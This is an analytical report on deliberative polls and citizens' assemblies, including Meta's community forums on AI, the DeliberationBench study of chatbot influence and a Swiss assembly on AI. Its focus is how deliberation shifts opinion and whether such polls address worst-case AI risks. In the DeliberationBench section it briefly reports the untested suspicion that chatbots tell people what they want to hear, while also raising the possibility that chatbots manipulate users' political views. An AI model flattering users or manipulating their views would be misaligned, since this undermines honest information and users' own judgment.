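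The two groups don't have to start at the same level, because the subtraction removes any constant difference between them. But it assumes that participants would have changed as much as the control group did if they hadn't deliberated. This is plausible over a few weeks in which the control group hardly changed, but the groups weren't perfectly matched. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, report that the share of people with no education beyond high school was 11 percentage points lower among participants than in the control group. If better-educated people respond differently to the same news, the estimate could include some of that difference in response.

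### Reading, talking, listening and being watched

The 13.76 points are the effect of the whole weekend, and the estimate doesn't show how much each part contributed. Participants read a briefing, argued in groups, heard experts and ate meals with people from the other party. They may also have started following the news more closely once they accepted the invitation. They knew that researchers and journalists were watching, and some may have rated the other party more kindly because they thought the organisers hoped for reconciliation.

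Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, tried to isolate the effect of the formal discussions with an experiment inside a deliberative poll near New Haven, Connecticut, in 2002. The poll covered the future of the local airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. Half of the groups discussed the airport first and the other half revenue sharing, and everyone answered the questionnaire again after the first session. By then, both halves had received the same invitation and briefing and had spent the same time under observation. If their answers on revenue sharing differed, the session about it was probably the reason.

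According to J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, participants who had discussed revenue sharing changed their views on it dramatically, while those who hadn't yet discussed it did not. Discussing the airport had a smaller effect. People had probably heard most of the airport arguments already, since the region's most popular newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the preceding year and mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. Two topics are too few to establish a rule, but J-PAL notes that views also changed more on less prominent issues in other deliberative polls. If this pattern holds, a poll on s-risks could produce very large changes, because few participants will have heard any of the arguments.

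A larger experiment in Tanzania compared the effects of information and deliberation. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, asked a nationally representative sample of voters what the country should do with newly discovered natural gas. Some participants only watched a documentary about gas policy, while others watched it and then deliberated for two days. Knowledge rose about equally in both groups, but only the people who deliberated measurably changed their opinions.

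This suggests that learning facts is not enough to change people's minds, and that organisers could improve factual knowledge much more cheaply with a video. That may not hold for every subject, since a short reminder shifted the answers in Schubert and colleagues' survey on extinction without any discussion.

Neither experiment separates the effects of discussion from those of hearing experts, because every deliberative session included both. The New Haven design accounts for the effect of being observed better than the Tanzanian one, where only one group spent two days at an event. However, people might still feel watched differently depending on the topic they discuss.

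### Knowledge, opinions and consistency

In America in One Room, opinions changed most visibly where the parties had been furthest apart. Fishkin and colleagues classified 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarised. On these, at least 15% of one party had chosen 0, at least 15% of the other had chosen 10, and most of the remaining members of each party leaned toward its end of the scale. After the weekend, the parties' mean ratings were closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. On 20, the parties had converged significantly compared with the control group. That count includes one proposal where the gap was not significantly smaller but the parties had ended up on the same side.

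| Proposal | Republicans in favour, before and after | Democrats in favour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Keep protecting immigrants who arrived illegally as children | 36% → 61% | 89% → 95% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 23% → 62% | 66% → 88% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 15% → 5% | 62% → 21% |

Both parties became more favourable to the trade agreement and less favourable to the bonds, so people didn't simply drift towards the middle. Democrats said they worried about the cost of some of the economic proposals, and about national policies, such as a $15 minimum wage, that ignored local differences.

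The evidence on knowledge is less clear. Fishkin and colleagues asked participants which party controlled the House and which controlled the Senate, which the weekend didn't cover. Participants did no better on these questions right after deliberating but did better ten months later, which the researchers take as a sign that they had begun to follow politics on their own. Farrar and colleagues report that participants in earlier polls typically learned a great deal about the topics, and that those who knew most at the end tended to have changed their views most. This doesn't prove that the knowledge changed their views, since knowledgeable participants may also be those who take the discussion most seriously.

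Researchers have also studied whether deliberation makes a group's collective preferences consistent. Suppose a third of the public ranks preventing extinction first, dystopia second and mass suffering third. Another third ranks dystopia first, then suffering, then extinction, and the rest rank suffering first, then extinction, then dystopia. Two thirds of the public would then rank extinction above dystopia, dystopia above suffering, and suffering above extinction. No priority would beat both of the others in one-on-one votes, even though each individual's ranking is consistent.

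Such cycles cannot happen if preferences are single-peaked, meaning the options can be arranged in a line so that everyone has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it. With three options, there must be one that nobody ranks last, which can then go in the middle. For the New Haven airport, the natural order is ending passenger flights, keeping the current service, and expanding it. Someone who most wants to end flights should then prefer the current service to an expansion.

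Real groups almost never meet this condition completely, so Farrar and colleagues measure how close they come:

*S* = *m* / *n*

Here *n* is the number of people and *m* is the size of the largest subgroup whose preferences fit a single line. If 80 of 100 people fit, *S* is 0.8. In the cycle above, *S* is two thirds, the lowest value possible with three options.

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2012) found that *S* increased after deliberation. The published version (2013) reports bigger increases on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn the public's top priority, but fitting the line isn't quite the same as the consistency that makes an individual's view better informed, since a perfectly consistent person may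 still not fit it. Farrar and colleagues also mention that participants may simply adopt the ordering that political elites use, in which case a higher *S* would partly measure how well people had learned the conventional way of seeing the issue.

### Ten months later

Fishkin and colleagues combined the answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). They asked participants the same questions again in July 2020.

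| Issue area | Before | Right after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Overall | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

About two thirds of the overall change had disappeared, and there seemed to be no lasting effect on policy opinions compared with the control group. The warmer feelings towards the other party had also faded considerably.

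Fishkin and colleagues reply that a consultation needs to measure what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards memories fade, and participants return to their usual friends and news sources, which here meant returning to a very bitter election campaign. This is a fair defence, since a later view isn't necessarily a better one. But stability is one test of a better-informed view, and America in One Room doesn't clearly pass it. The reversal may have been reasonable if participants met good new arguments during the campaign, but if they just forgot why they had changed their minds, the original change was less solid than it looked. Nobody asked the policy questions between the last day of the weekend and the following July, so it's also unclear how quickly the change faded.

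One difference did last until October 2020, when Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by only 3.8 points in the control group. The researchers attribute this to a "civic awakening", meaning that participants followed the campaign more closely and had more confidence in their own opinions. The raw gap exaggerates the effect, because participants had been somewhat more liberal from the start. When the researchers used the control group to predict participants' votes from their earlier characteristics, the predictions were about right for most people. The exceptions were mainly people with scores between 3 and 5, who favoured Biden more than predicted. Deliberation may have changed some people's votes, but it probably didn't increase Biden's lead by the full 24 points.

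### Objections and replies

Fishkin co-wrote the studies of America in One Room, New Haven and Tanzania, as well as the largest study of group dynamics in deliberative polls. He also owns the trademark on "Deliberative Polling", which supports research at Stanford. His involvement doesn't make the results wrong, but they would be more convincing if researchers with no stake in the method had repeated them.

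**Whoever writes the briefing steers the result.** Opposing advisers are the main safeguard, and participants can also look beyond the briefing by questioning experts. A slanted briefing could still slant the discussion, even though information alone changed no opinions in Tanzania, because moderators make sure that groups discuss the briefing's arguments. In America in One Room, opinion moved to the left in four of the five issue areas and to the right on the economy. A critic could blame the materials for the large shift on immigration, but the arguments on that side may have been better, or participants may have been moved by one another's stories, as many had undocumented relatives or acquaintances. The poll can't distinguish these explanations, because everyone received the same briefing. Balance is also harder to check for extinction and mass suffering, which don't have two opposing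 parties who can each complain about unfair treatment, and someone would first have to decide which moral views to include.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein predicts that a deliberating group will move further in the direction it already leaned, which he calls the law of group polarisation. If nine of thirteen members mildly favour a proposal, the group will hear more arguments for it than against it. Members also compare themselves with the others and may shift to fit in. Group polarisation is different from partisan polarisation, the distance between two parties, and a group can show one without the other.

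Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for polarisation in 21 deliberative polls, using 2,601 observations, each of one small group's views on one issue. On a scale from 0 to 1, a group that starts at an average of 0.6 and moves to 0.7 has polarised, while one that moves to 0.5 has moderated. Groups polarised in 45.4% of cases, and the average movement was only 0.022, towards the middle. Sandefur and colleagues likewise found no sign that the initial majority in a group pulled the others along. This may well be because deliberative polls, unlike everyday conversation, provide balanced materials and keep answers secret.

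These figures make it unlikely that deliberative polls routinely push groups to extremes. Luskin and colleagues go further and suggest that one would expect an even split if people were weighing the merits of the arguments. But random drift would also tend to produce an even split. Some of the apparent moderation may also be a statistical artefact, since a group that looks unusually extreme on the first questionnaire, partly by chance, will tend to look less extreme on the second.

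Male, richer or better-educated members don't seem to dominate deliberating groups. If they did, groups should move towards those members' initial views. Luskin and colleagues found that this happened in 44.7% to 48.5% of cases, depending on which advantage they looked at, so groups moved away slightly more often. In Tanzania, groups didn't move towards the views of men, particular social classes or their facilitators either. This is good evidence against domination by socially advantaged members, but it doesn't rule out domination by talkative ones. A persuasive retired nurse could sway a whole group without belonging to any of the advantaged categories, and the statistics wouldn't show it. The spread of opinion within groups also narrowed in 59.5% of cases, which could reflect shared learning or a mild pressure to agree.

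**Volunteers differ from refusers.** A random sample stops being random once people decline to take part. In New Haven, 133 of the 1,032 people interviewed came, or about 13%. They were more educated than those who stayed away, but similar in income, gender, race and voter registration. Organisers pay participants ($200 in New Haven) to attract people who wouldn't come for the subject alone, and compare them with those who declined. In America in One Room, participants and the control group also gave nearly identical answers at the start about whether people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons. People who give up a weekend may still be unusually willing to change their minds. A control group can't show how those who refused would have reacted, so the estimated effect strictly applies only to the kind of person who comes.

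### Why the later view should count as better

Even if the organisers have answered all of these objections, someone still has to explain why the answers participants gave at the end of the event deserve more weight than the ones they gave before it.

Luskin and colleagues define a person's "full-consideration attitude" as the one they would hold with unlimited information and reflection, and assume that it best fits the person's values and interests. They define the appropriateness of an actual attitude, on a scale from 0 to 1, as 1 minus its distance from the full-consideration attitude. For example, if Dana's full-consideration support for a proposal is 0.8 and Dana's actual support moves from 0.4 to 0.6 over the weekend, the appropriateness of Dana's attitude rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

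Nobody can observe the 0.8, so nobody can check whether a weekend moved Dana towards it. The argument has to rely on the process instead. If people learn accurate facts, hear both sides and reflect honestly, their views should usually get closer to what unlimited reflection would produce. This seems reasonable for the trade agreement, where participants may not have known what it would do for them.

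It's less clear for worst-case priorities. Under the definition, a person's values are given and the question is which policy fits them, but someone who has never thought about how much happiness would make up for a minute of torture may not have a settled value on it. Farrar and colleagues accept that participants sometimes reweight their values during a poll. One group might then persuade Dana that three units of happiness outweigh a unit of suffering, and another that even a hundred are too few, with no fact about which answer is closer to Dana's real view.

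Fishkin and colleagues can reply that they aim to clarify what the public wants and never promised the correct answer. On this view, people's judgments are a better expression of what they want when reached under good conditions. Other theorists defend deliberation because it leads to better decisions. I think the claim about what the public wants is more defensible, but it requires repeatable results. If a second random sample with the same briefing came to very different conclusions, we couldn't learn from either sample what the public would think under good conditions.

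### DeliberationBench

Chatbots can change people's political views, which is bad if they manipulate people and fine if they inform them, so developers need a way to tell the difference. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing a chatbot's influence with that of a deliberative poll, relying on the assumption that deliberation improves opinions. If conversations with the chatbot move people in the same direction as deliberation did, that counts in its favour. People with different politics might accept this standard because it doesn't require them to agree on which opinions are right.

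The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, including America in One Room and a forum on chatbots that Meta sponsored. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models that were popular in 2025. Three quarters discussed a topic from the polls, and a control group talked about travel. The conversations about poll topics lasted ten minutes on average.

Across the proposals, the opinions of people who talked with AI tended to shift in the same direction as in the original polls, and the control group showed no such pattern. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which shrank by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale in the original polls, didn't shrink measurably after the conversations with AI. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chatbots are more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear, though they didn't test this.

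In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge that the benchmark assumes that shifts in deliberative polls come mainly from good influences such as information, reflection and discussion, and that a different random sample would not have shifted in a dramatically different way. The experiment gives the first assumption a little support. A person alone with a chatbot has no group to conform to, so if opinions still move the same way, conformity probably doesn't fully explain the shifts in the polls. However, the agreement could also arise because the models and the people who write briefings draw on the same experts and share those experts' blind spots.

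The researchers don't want developers to train models to match the polls as closely as possible. A chatbot might have information that the briefing left out, in which case it would be right to move people the other way. Poll results also go out of date, and the researchers excluded immigration because the relevant facts had changed since 2019. They recommend investigating each large difference by looking at the arguments people heard before deciding whether the chatbot or the poll had the better influence.

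## Deliberative polls about AI, including Meta's community forums

Researchers have held deliberative polls about AI in at least ten countries since 2022. Several were "community forums" that Meta organised with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. Participants have discussed whether chatbots should seem human and whether an algorithm should help to decide who gets parole. Extinction and mass suffering don't appear among the published topics, so these polls don't measure what the public thinks about worst cases. They show how much opinions about an unfamiliar technology change when people deliberate, and how easily a change that would have happened anyway can be mistaken for an effect of deliberation.

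Meta started in 2022 with a pilot on climate misinformation and a forum on bullying in virtual reality, then held forums on AI. The virtual reality forum drew over 6,000 people in 32 countries, according to *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* by Broxmeyer, then a governance director at Meta.

### Chatbots, October 2023

The first AI forum took place over a weekend in October 2023, with 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta chose the countries, which all have many Meta users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) treats the forum as four independent polls, since each country had its own sample and held discussions in its own language. The overall question was which principles should guide how generative AI engages with users. The organisers turned this into 38 proposals with arguments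 for and against, on topics such as offensive jokes, personal data and romantic relationships with chatbots.

The polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its opt-in panels, and 5,476 of them were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them to deliberate and put the other 1,502 in the control group. This partly addresses the volunteer problem, because everyone in the control group had also shown an interest. But only 39% of the people invited to deliberate took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey, so the participants may still have been keener than the control group.

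Participants met by video in 166 small groups, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Software moderated the groups instead of a person, managing the queue of speakers, prompting people who hadn't spoken and intervening if somebody was rude.

One proposal would let chatbots use people's past conversations to offer the best experience, "even if the user is not informed". Participants rated it from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). After deliberation, the American mean fell from 5.11 to 4.15, and the share who opposed the proposal rose from 35.7% to 51.8%. But the control group's mean also fell, from 5.14 to 4.77. Subtracting that change leaves an estimated effect of about −0.60 points. The effect is significant at the 1% level, meaning that if deliberation made no difference, fewer than one in a hundred polls would show an effect this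 large by chance.

More than a third of the American drop therefore also happened among people who didn't deliberate. The other countries show why this matters. (The effects differ slightly from what the rounded means would give.)

| Country | Participants, before and after | Control group, before and after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 → 4.02 | 5.75 → 5.85 | −1.15 (significant at 0.1%) |
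| Germany | 4.14 → 3.23 | 4.43 → 3.98 | −0.46 (not significant) |
| Spain | 5.04 → 4.34 | 5.07 → 4.85 | −0.49 (significant at 5%) |
| United States | 5.11 → 4.15 | 5.14 → 4.77 | −0.60 (significant at 1%) |

German participants moved almost as far as the Americans, and their change is highly significant when tested without the control group. But the German control group moved about half as far in the same direction, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. Brazil had the largest effect in the forum because its control group hardly moved. Even there the comparison isn't perfect, since the Brazilian participants started out 0.67 points less favourable than the control group.

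The same proposal produced the largest effect in the United States. In Germany, the largest effect was a 1.01-point rise in support for chatbots that rely mainly on sources from the user's own national organisations. In Spain, it was a 0.99-point rise in support for letting chatbots use past conversations if users know about it and can view and delete their history.

These are the extremes. Chang and colleagues estimated effects for 36 ratings in each of the four countries, and 30 of the 144 estimates were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about seven, so deliberation changed some opinions, but on most proposals the average stayed close to where it would have been without the forum. Individuals may still have moved in opposite directions, which an average can't show. Chang and colleagues point out that an opinion that stays the same after people hear all the counterarguments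 is also a considered judgment.

Participants learned a modest amount. The share of American participants who knew that a chatbot hallucinates when it produces false information rose from 34% to 49.6%. About half still got the question wrong, although the briefing materials contained the answer. When Broxmeyer announced the results, she wrote that participants' perspectives had changed by as much as 20.5% on some questions. That number matches the German improvement on the hallucination question, from 39.5% to 60%, but that question tests knowledge rather than opinion.

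### Agents and glasses

The next forum, in October 2024, concerned AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports nearly 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of 1,033. Participants considered how agents should provide proactive, personalised experiences and how agents and users should interact. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the lab's parent research centre, describes views on 19 proposals. Participants wanted to actively choose what an agent remembers about them, and were less comfortable with agents that complete tasks without making this clear to the user. They also favoured human-like agents that respond to emotional cues, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy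 Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

Some of the largest changes were in people's general view of AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compared ten national samples, and the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose in all ten. It rose from 76% to 87.8% in Turkey and from 77.2% to 88.7% in Nigeria, but only from 62.7% to 63.8% in South Africa. The comparison doesn't include control groups, so part of the rise may have happened in them too.

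If deliberation does make people more positive about AI, it may be because they learn that their fears were exaggerated, or because the briefings draw their attention to useful products. A briefing about worst cases might well have the opposite effect. Participants didn't simply become more permissive, though, as the proposal on past conversations shows.

The American results also depended a lot on when the poll took place. In 2023, the share who saw a positive impact rose from 49.8% before deliberation to 54.4% after it. In 2025, it rose from 38.2% to 47.2% in a new American sample. The share before deliberation had fallen by 11.6 points in two years, more than it rose during either forum. Some of that drop may come from differences between the samples, but public opinion will probably have moved by the time anyone repeats a deliberative poll a few years later.

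That 2025 sample came from Meta's forum on AI wearables, held in November with about 300 people in the United States and 250 in India, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*. The forum's guiding questions, listed in Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables*, were how expectations of privacy will change as the devices spread and who should decide the rules for them. Most of the proposals were about AI glasses.

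The largest American shift was on whether workplaces and schools should decide how people use the glasses there. The mean rating rose from 6.53 to 7.83, and support from 62.7% to 80.4%. Participants worried about students cheating and about data security at work. The mean rating for having no rules in these places fell from 3.42 to 2.29. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also surveyed a control group twice, but the American results compare the two groups only on their starting views. The shifts are thus before-and-after differences, and the German result from 2023 is a reason to be careful with those.

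The organisers repeated some of the questions for a future ten years away in which many people wear AI glasses. After deliberation, 85.5% of American participants wanted to control for themselves when the glasses process their surroundings and record, and 82.6% wanted the same in the imagined future. People may hold this view on principle, or the scenario may have been too similar to the present to make them reconsider. If it was too similar, a poll about permanent dictatorship would need much richer scenarios.

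Two features of this forum could matter for any large online poll. Participants could question a chatbot that answered only from the briefing materials. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that 56.5% of the American participants and 85.2% of the Indian participants used it. Those who did may have received rather different information from those who didn't. The second feature is the discussion platform, which 20% of the Americans agreed sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions. Participants in America in One Room overwhelmingly rejected a similar statement about their human moderators. The questions weren't identical, but the contrast is large enough that organisers should find out what the software did to give people this impression.

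### The industry-wide forum

Also in November 2025, Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft had 503 people in the United States and India deliberate about AI agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent finalised it. They also preferred agents that ask users about their cultural norms over agents that assume them.

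Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists much the same findings and adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. The earlier forums on chatbots and agents found a similar preference for disclosure. This preference is more convincing than any single shift in opinion because it has appeared in several countries, with different samples and products.

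### Decisions about people's lives

A Norwegian study provides some of the clearest evidence that deliberation can change views about AI. NORCE's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* lists the Research Council of Norway as the funder, so the study also had no company sponsor. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) asked about three decisions the government might use AI for: where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and whom to release on parole.

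They held two events, in June and September 2022. According to the study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), 118 people deliberated and 89 were in the control group. Both groups rated their support from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly).

| Use of AI | Participants, before and after | Control group, before and after |
|---|---|---|
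| Settling refugees | 4.28 → 5.22 | 4.19 → 4.26 |
| Inviting people on sick leave to a meeting | 4.32 → 5.17 | 4.00 → 4.06 |
| Granting parole | 3.58 → 4.49 | 3.49 → 3.42 |

The control group's views barely changed, and the estimated effects were between 0.85 and 1.0 points, all significant at the 1% level. On the parole question, the average participant went from slight opposition to slight support. These effects are larger than most of those in Meta's chatbot forum, even though they were measured on a shorter scale.

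Arnesen and colleagues stress that participants became more supportive after learning more about the concrete uses. It's less clear that this knowledge caused the change. The researchers asked people how well they knew the subject but didn't test them, so participants may have only felt better informed. The Norwegians also talked in groups and heard experts, and in the Tanzanian gas experiment, information alone didn't measurably change opinions.

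The sample is another weakness. The researchers recruited 207 people for the two groups combined, less than 1% of the about 24,000 Norwegians drawn at random. Of those recruited, 61% had higher education, compared with 37% of everyone drawn. Weighting the answers by age, gender and county barely changed the results, but these weights don't correct for education.

It is doubtful that the Norwegian result would carry over to worst-case priorities. Someone who learns how officials currently settle refugees can compare AI with that system and may decide that the system is worse than they thought. People can learn facts about extinction or mass suffering, but they have no everyday practice to compare those facts with.

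The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also polled Americans on AI regulation in October 2025. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the agenda came from proposals in the Colorado Consumer AI Act, a law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. Topics included the workplace, health care, housing, and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop and use such systems. The lab compared 202 participants from across the country with a control group of 273, and 52 participants from Colorado with a control group of 67.

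Only large effects are easy to detect with samples of this size. Even if the 52 Coloradans were a random sample, a percentage based on their answers would have a margin of error of about 14 points, compared with about 7 for the national sample. Deliberation would have to change opinion a lot before anyone could confidently say that Colorado's residents differ from other Americans.

### What the organisers didn't ask

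None of the published questions from the chatbot and wearables forums mentions extinction, catastrophe, losing control of AI, or large-scale suffering. The organisers' topic lists for the other polls don't include these subjects either. The worries in the chatbot questionnaire were about matters such as fake news, biased data, privacy and students losing the ability to think critically. The table shows how close each poll came to asking about worst cases.

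| Poll | Where the agenda came from | Closest published topic to a worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2022 | Researchers with public funding | AI in parole decisions |
| Chatbots, 2023 | Meta, with Stanford | Human-like chatbots whose users don't know what they are |
| Agents, 2024 | Meta, with Stanford | Agents that complete tasks without telling the user |
| National deliberation, 2025 | A Colorado law | Algorithms in employment, health care and housing |
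| Wearables, 2025 | Meta, with Stanford | Glasses that decide for themselves what to record |
| Industry-wide forum, 2025 | Questions AI companies were considering | Agents in high-stakes medical and financial tasks |

The question about glasses does concern machine autonomy. After deliberation, 72.7% of American participants opposed glasses that always process their surroundings and decide on their own when to record, up from 54.7%. But they objected mainly because of other people's privacy and the security of their own data. Their answers don't show how bad they think it would be for humanity to permanently lose control of AI, or whether they would rather risk that than extinction.

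### Whether sponsors choose safe questions

A company that pays for a poll has a reason to avoid questions whose answers could hurt it. Meta could ask how chatbots should use personal data, and learn something useful for its products, without ever asking whether it should build more capable AI at all. The industry-wide forum is open to the same criticism, since Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes its subject as questions the industry was already considering. Even people close to the forums are wary of leaving such choices to companies. Stanford CDDRL warns that competition and profit may lead companies to overlook ethical problems. In *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that advised the industry-wide forum, argues that the evolution of agents "shouldn’t be decided only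 by labs".

The organisers respond mostly by describing their procedures. Meta says a suitable topic is significant, poses real dilemmas, and affects a whole area of governance rather than a single product. Outside experts check the briefing materials, and for the industry-wide forum these experts included academics and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. Stanford publishes the results, and its Deliberative Democracy Lab says Meta is supporting independent researchers who will evaluate the data.

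These safeguards are worth having, and some of the questions could produce answers a company wouldn't like. Participants turned against letting chatbots use past conversations without telling people, which a company might have wanted to do, and the results are public. But outside experts who check a briefing for balance only assess how it treats questions that somebody else chose, so they could approve a fair discussion of romantic chatbots even though it leaves out extinction.

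Worst-case priorities are significant, difficult and broad, so Meta's criteria don't explain why they were left out. Meta may have been protecting itself, but a more innocent explanation is that a product team can do little with a public ranking of extinction and dystopia. The Colorado and Norwegian agendas also left out worst cases, though neither came from a company. Sponsors of all kinds seem to prefer questions about decisions they expect to face soon.

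It's also hard to tell how much influence the answers have had. In April 2024 Broxmeyer wrote that Meta's teams had been reviewing the chatbot findings because they could help with planning. The company later promised to disclose more about how it uses the results, and the Stanford lab planned calls to update past participants. In June 2026 Meta's overview page on its forums listed only one concrete change, "mute assist", an automatic speech-detection tool for virtual worlds that followed the 2022 forum on bullying. Meta says that forums often address long-term questions, so results may take time to affect its decisions.

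Other companies have responded in general terms. Joelle Pineau, the chief AI officer of Cohere, said the industry-wide results underscored the importance of the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. That may be true, but a company doesn't have to change anything when results confirm its priorities. A better test of the forums' influence would be a case where a company dropped a plan after participants rejected it.

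## Citizens' assemblies on AI and how they reach joint recommendations

Members of a citizens' assembly have more say over the agenda than participants in Meta's forums, who rated proposals that the organisers had written. Assembly members help decide which issues matter most, question witnesses, sometimes ask for additional witnesses, and draft and vote on recommendations. An assembly can therefore show whether people bring up extinction or mass suffering without being asked. But its main product is a text that the members agreed on together, and individual opinions are much harder to recover from that than from a questionnaire.

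### From the lottery to the vote

EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised a citizens' assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The association Demoscan designed the procedure. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes each step.

Assemblies usually hold their lottery in two stages because so few people accept an invitation. The Swiss Federal Statistical Office drew 7,000 random addresses. Of the people who got a letter, 734 filled in an online questionnaire about AI, and 177 of those were willing and available to attend for four days, about one for every 40 addresses drawn.

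The second stage was a weighted draw among the 177, which corrects for some groups volunteering more often than others. Suppose 100 people volunteer for 20 places, and half of them are graduates, compared with 35% of the population. Seven places should go to graduates, so each graduate gets a 14% chance (7 of 50) and everyone else a 26% chance (13 of 50). The Swiss organisers set such targets for age, sex, education and political position, and tried to meet them all at once.

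| | Answered the survey | Willing and available | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 734 | 177 | 40 |
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Furthest right (8–10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| From the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The weights can't correct for anything the questionnaire didn't cover. Nine out of ten people never answered the letter, and the organisers suspect that the technical subject put off some who felt they didn't know enough about AI. Forty people are also too few to measure public opinion, since even a perfect random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 15 points.

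The members met over two weekends. On the first day they agreed on rules for discussion, heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, and talked to two members of the national parliament. On the second day they questioned experts again, then worked in groups to list the issues that mattered to them. The full assembly then voted, leaving eight clusters of issues.

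On the third day, each group argued for the five clusters it thought most important. The assembly merged some clusters and stopped treating one as a separate theme. Five new groups then took one issue each and wrote objectives for it. On the last day, the groups drafted proposals, some for society and some for policymakers, and the whole assembly debated them. When there were too many proposals, members voted on which to keep. The organisers edited the final wording on a large screen so everyone could see what changed.

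### What the Swiss asked for

The 734 survey respondents were divided about AI's impact on society, with 37% positive, 31% negative and 30% neutral. However, 90% thought that AI systems should always tell users they are dealing with a machine, and 70% wanted public authorities to control AI development strictly. Most respondents (57%) trusted universities, while 42% trusted Swiss authorities, 10% technology companies and about 2% social media companies. When asked who should be mainly responsible for governing AI, 31% chose the Swiss government and 27% didn't know.

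The assembly settled on five issues:

- **The role of the state:** a new federal office for AI, lasting funds for research, and a role for citizens in checking the national AI strategy.
- **Access and education:** public courses on AI, help for people who become dependent on it, and more money for sport, theatre and other activities that bring people together.
- **Work:** retraining, financial protection, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.
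- **Traceability:** a label for works made by humans, a right for authors to keep their work away from AI, and stronger copyright.
- **Responsible practices:** lessons on data protection and scams from childhood, an independent audit body, and a federal task force against cybercrime.

EPFL AI Center counts 20 proposals but prints 19. Most of them match something that worried people in the survey, with one large exception.

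| Worry | Very or extremely concerned | Closest proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking and cyberattacks | 81% | Task force against cybercrime |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | 77% | Label for human-made works |
| Loss of privacy | 65% | Lessons on data protection |
| AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% | None that addresses it directly |
| Job losses | 59% | Levy on providers, retraining |
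| Biased or unfair decisions | 50% | Independent audit body |

Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI also did well when respondents could pick up to two priorities for Swiss policy, with 21.3% of all answers. Data protection got 36.4% of answers, and 68% of respondents picked it. By the same ratio, about 40% of respondents must have picked preventing uncontrolled AI.

The 40 members may have been less worried than the 734 respondents, or may have thought that Switzerland could do little about dangerous AI. The speakers may also have influenced them. The topics the organisers list include the history of AI, its resource needs, open models, digital sovereignty and regulation, but not catastrophic risk. The dropped theme might also have been about dangerous AI, but the organisers don't name it.

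The members thought AI was advancing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics". They wanted the authorities to act without delay, but didn't ask developers to slow down. They also wanted to limit how far AI systems can make decisions on their own, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master". This is as close as the assembly came to addressing long-term danger, and extinction, mass suffering and permanent dictatorship don't appear in its conclusions. The remarks on pace and control come from a preamble that summarises what members said at the end, but the members formally approved only the issues, objectives and proposals.

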